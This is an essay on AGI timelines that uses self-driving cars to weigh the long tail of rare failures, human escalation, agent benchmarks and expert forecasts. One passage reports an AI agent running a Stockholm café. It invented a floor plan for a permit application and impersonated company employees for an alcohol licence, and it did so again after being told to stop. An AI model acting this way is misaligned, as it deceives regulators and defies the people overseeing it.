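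This supports using agents widely before they are very reliable. It's weaker as an argument that AGI is near, because in most occupations some mistakes are minor and others are serious. Someone will probably read an accountant's draft memo and be able to correct it, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. Wiblin also points out that a company still needs its staff as long as there are tasks that agents never complete, however often they try.

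### Stopping or asking for help

A system that recognises a case it can't handle can pass it to a person. Karpathy thinks this can make a technology look more finished than it is. He said of driverless cars that "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight, though he admitted he didn't know the details of Waymo's operation. Brooks counts three groups who support Waymo's cars: agents whom passengers can call, staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who come to shut a door left open.

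An AI agent that sometimes needs human help can still be very useful. If an agent does 90% of a job and a person does the rest at the usual speed, one person can cover ten jobs. If the agent does 99%, one person can cover 100. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make a profit.

Human professionals also ask colleagues for help, so an agent that asked no more often than they do could still count as AGI. An agent that asked ten times as often would be leaving part of the job to someone else.

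The agent also has to realise that it needs help. According to The Decoder, Karpathy complained in early 2026 that models make wrong assumptions and don't seek clarification. Wiblin describes an AI agent called Mona, set up by the company Andon Labs, that manages a café in Stockholm. Mona made up the café's floor plan when it applied for permission to put seats outside. It also posed as an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and after people told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

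### Reasoning through an unfamiliar case

Patel suggested that self-driving cars took so long to develop partly because engineers had to build perception and common sense almost from nothing. Language models now have a good deal of both. A model doesn't need special training to understand a person waving traffic down the road, so moving AI into a new kind of work might be like taking a driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy replied that he didn't know how much models could do without extra work, and that they still had many gaps.

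Karpathy later gave an example of such a gap. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, a leading model may advise them to walk, even though the same model can reorganise a 100,000-line program. He attributes this unevenness to training, which makes models strongest where answers are easy to verify and where developers choose to focus.

Models also used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", a mistake that developers have since patched. Wentworth's view is right if each such error needs its own patch, while Patel's is closer if better models stop making these errors without specific training. Famous examples can't settle this because developers can train on them. Researchers would need a steady supply of new examples, kept private until after the test.

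Developers train models heavily on code and mathematics because a computer can score the answers. Much depends on how much this training improves them at other work. Wiblin thinks strong spillovers might bring models to human level in work such as running a small business, while weak ones would leave them superhuman at programming but mediocre at open-ended projects. As far as he can tell, nobody outside the companies knows how large the spillovers are.

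### Letting AI do the repairs

Even if each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, always takes the same amount of work, AI may be able to do most of that work. Karpathy's new team at Anthropic is a step toward this.

How much time this saves depends on how much of the work is engineering. Suppose a nine takes two years: 18 months of engineering and six months of waiting for rare failures to appear in use. If AI does the engineering ten times faster, the nine takes just under eight months. Even if the engineering took no time, the six-month wait would remain. That wait also gets longer with each nine unless use of the system grows tenfold each time.

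In software, agents can shorten the wait for feedback by generating and running huge numbers of tests, but in business strategy, a company may have to wait months to learn whether a decision was good. Computing power could also be a limit. Wiblin thinks that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, its research might go only twice as fast, or 10 or 20 times as fast.

### How good a guide driving is

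Twelve years after Karpathy's perfect ride, Waymo served 13 areas and its driverless cars were not driving on freeways. Rare failures are only part of the reason for this slow progress. Karpathy thinks Waymo has few cars because they are not yet economical, and he agreed with Patel that digital work is far easier to change and spread than anything physical.

Cost, hardware and regulation don't fully explain Tesla's delay, though. Its customers had already bought the cars and driven billions of supervised miles in them, yet in May 2026 Tesla still didn't offer them unsupervised driving. Regulation is also sometimes a response to driving failures. California closed its freeways to Waymo after the company's cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes.

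| | Driving | Office work and research | Effect on progress compared with driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Often less than a second | Usually minutes or longer | Faster |
| Size of the model | Limited by the need for quick decisions | Can be much larger | Faster |
| Cost of one more worker | A whole car | Computing time | Faster |
| Undoing a mistake | Rarely possible after a crash | Often possible, but not for a leak or a payment | Usually faster |
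| Variety of work | One activity | Thousands of activities | Slower |
| Judging the result | Crashes and violations are fairly clear | Clear for much code and mathematics, unclear for strategy | Mixed |

The evidence from driving therefore applies best to jobs in which agents act on their own and mistakes do serious harm, and poorly to programming or mathematical research, where an agent can usually try again.

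There is also some direct evidence about messier work. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500. Wiblin reports that the final balance of the best available models rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. The Stockholm café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. A San Francisco shop that Andon Labs put under another AI manager went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mainly because of the rent. AA-Briefcase tests models on a month's work in fields such as product management, and the leading model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

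These results are from July 2026 or earlier, and new cafés run by people often fail too. But most of the mistakes Wiblin describes were made in routine work. Mona missed deadlines for ordering food and bought 120 eggs for a café with nowhere to cook them, and the shop's manager gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. A manager that planned this badly would still lose money even if it handled every unusual event perfectly. Poor judgement in ordinary situations may delay AGI as much as the long tail does, and the driving analogy largely doesn't cover this problem.

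### How the definition changes the date

Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, argues that such disputes usually come down to definitions. The loosest definition makes the long tail almost irrelevant. Sequoia Capital's *2026* declares that AGI is already here because agents can work on long tasks. Agents can meet that standard while still failing some of those tasks. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, so it has a financial interest in enthusiasm about AI. FutureSearch (2026) compares forecasts using a stricter definition, under which AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, but even this leaves room for whole categories of work that AI can't do.

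The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a much stricter definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It also had to be commercially available at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system existed.

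The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, was 2047. Combined into a single forecast, the experts' answers give a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% around 2057, later than the 2050 median, because the forecast includes a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

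This definition allows a system to fail completely on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, so it can skip some rare kinds of work. On the other tasks it has to beat a very good professional, including in unusual cases that the professional handles well. The requirement to do this in every occupation matters most, because a single difficult one can delay AGI by years.

Suppose there are 300 such occupations, and the dates on which AI masters them follow a bell curve centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of five years. AI would have mastered half of them by 2032, but probably wouldn't master the last one until about 2046. Two people who agree about the pace of progress could therefore give dates for AGI 14 years apart, if one requires AI to master half the occupations and the other requires all of them. The gap would be smaller if one missing ability, such as learning quickly on the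 job, were holding back many of the occupations.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Wiblin | AI fully automates AI research | Plausible in 2028, but possibly not until the mid-2030s |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
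| Experts | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

### What the forecasts assume about rare cases

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon often start from the growth of time horizons on software tasks. To get from there to AGI, a forecaster has to assume that the horizon at high reliability will grow along with the 50% horizon, or that checking and retrying will make up the difference. They also have to assume that progress on tidy tasks will carry over to messy ones.

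Some forecasters avoid part of this problem by predicting that AI research will be automated first. In an interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects progress to accelerate once AI does all the research. He thinks limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data will then "melt away relatively quickly". On this view, AI only has to be good enough at research, where it can discard or repeat a failed experiment, for the acceleration to start. It can do this before it handles the long tail of every occupation, and later systems would then learn rare cases from very few examples.

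Erdil doubts that AI could make research so much more productive while computing power and data stay roughly fixed. He puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Wiblin questions an earlier step, because nobody knows how wide a range of skills automated research requires. If it requires the best human researchers' judgement as well as programming skill, the long tail could delay the acceleration.

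The definition used in the panel's long-range forecasts includes rare cases, but the median forecasts don't show how much the panellists worried about them. Many panellists expected slower progress on METR's benchmark than the trend implied. When the survey began in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every 4.3 to 7 months, it would reach eight hours during 2027. The median superforecaster expected it to do so in 2028, and the median expert in 2030. Before the survey closed, an early version of Claude Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to what both groups expected for the end of 2026.

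GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon may since have passed eight hours. Its 50% horizon is about a 40-hour working week, and the earlier Claude models had 80% horizons between a tenth and a quarter as long as their 50% horizons. If the same is true of GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is between four and ten hours.

Experts who underestimated progress on this benchmark may also have predicted too late a date for AGI. But the benchmark consists of fairly tidy software tasks, while their AGI date depends on when AI masters the last occupation. Wiblin thinks one of the most important open questions is whether the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy work is closing, and he knows of no evaluation that can measure it.
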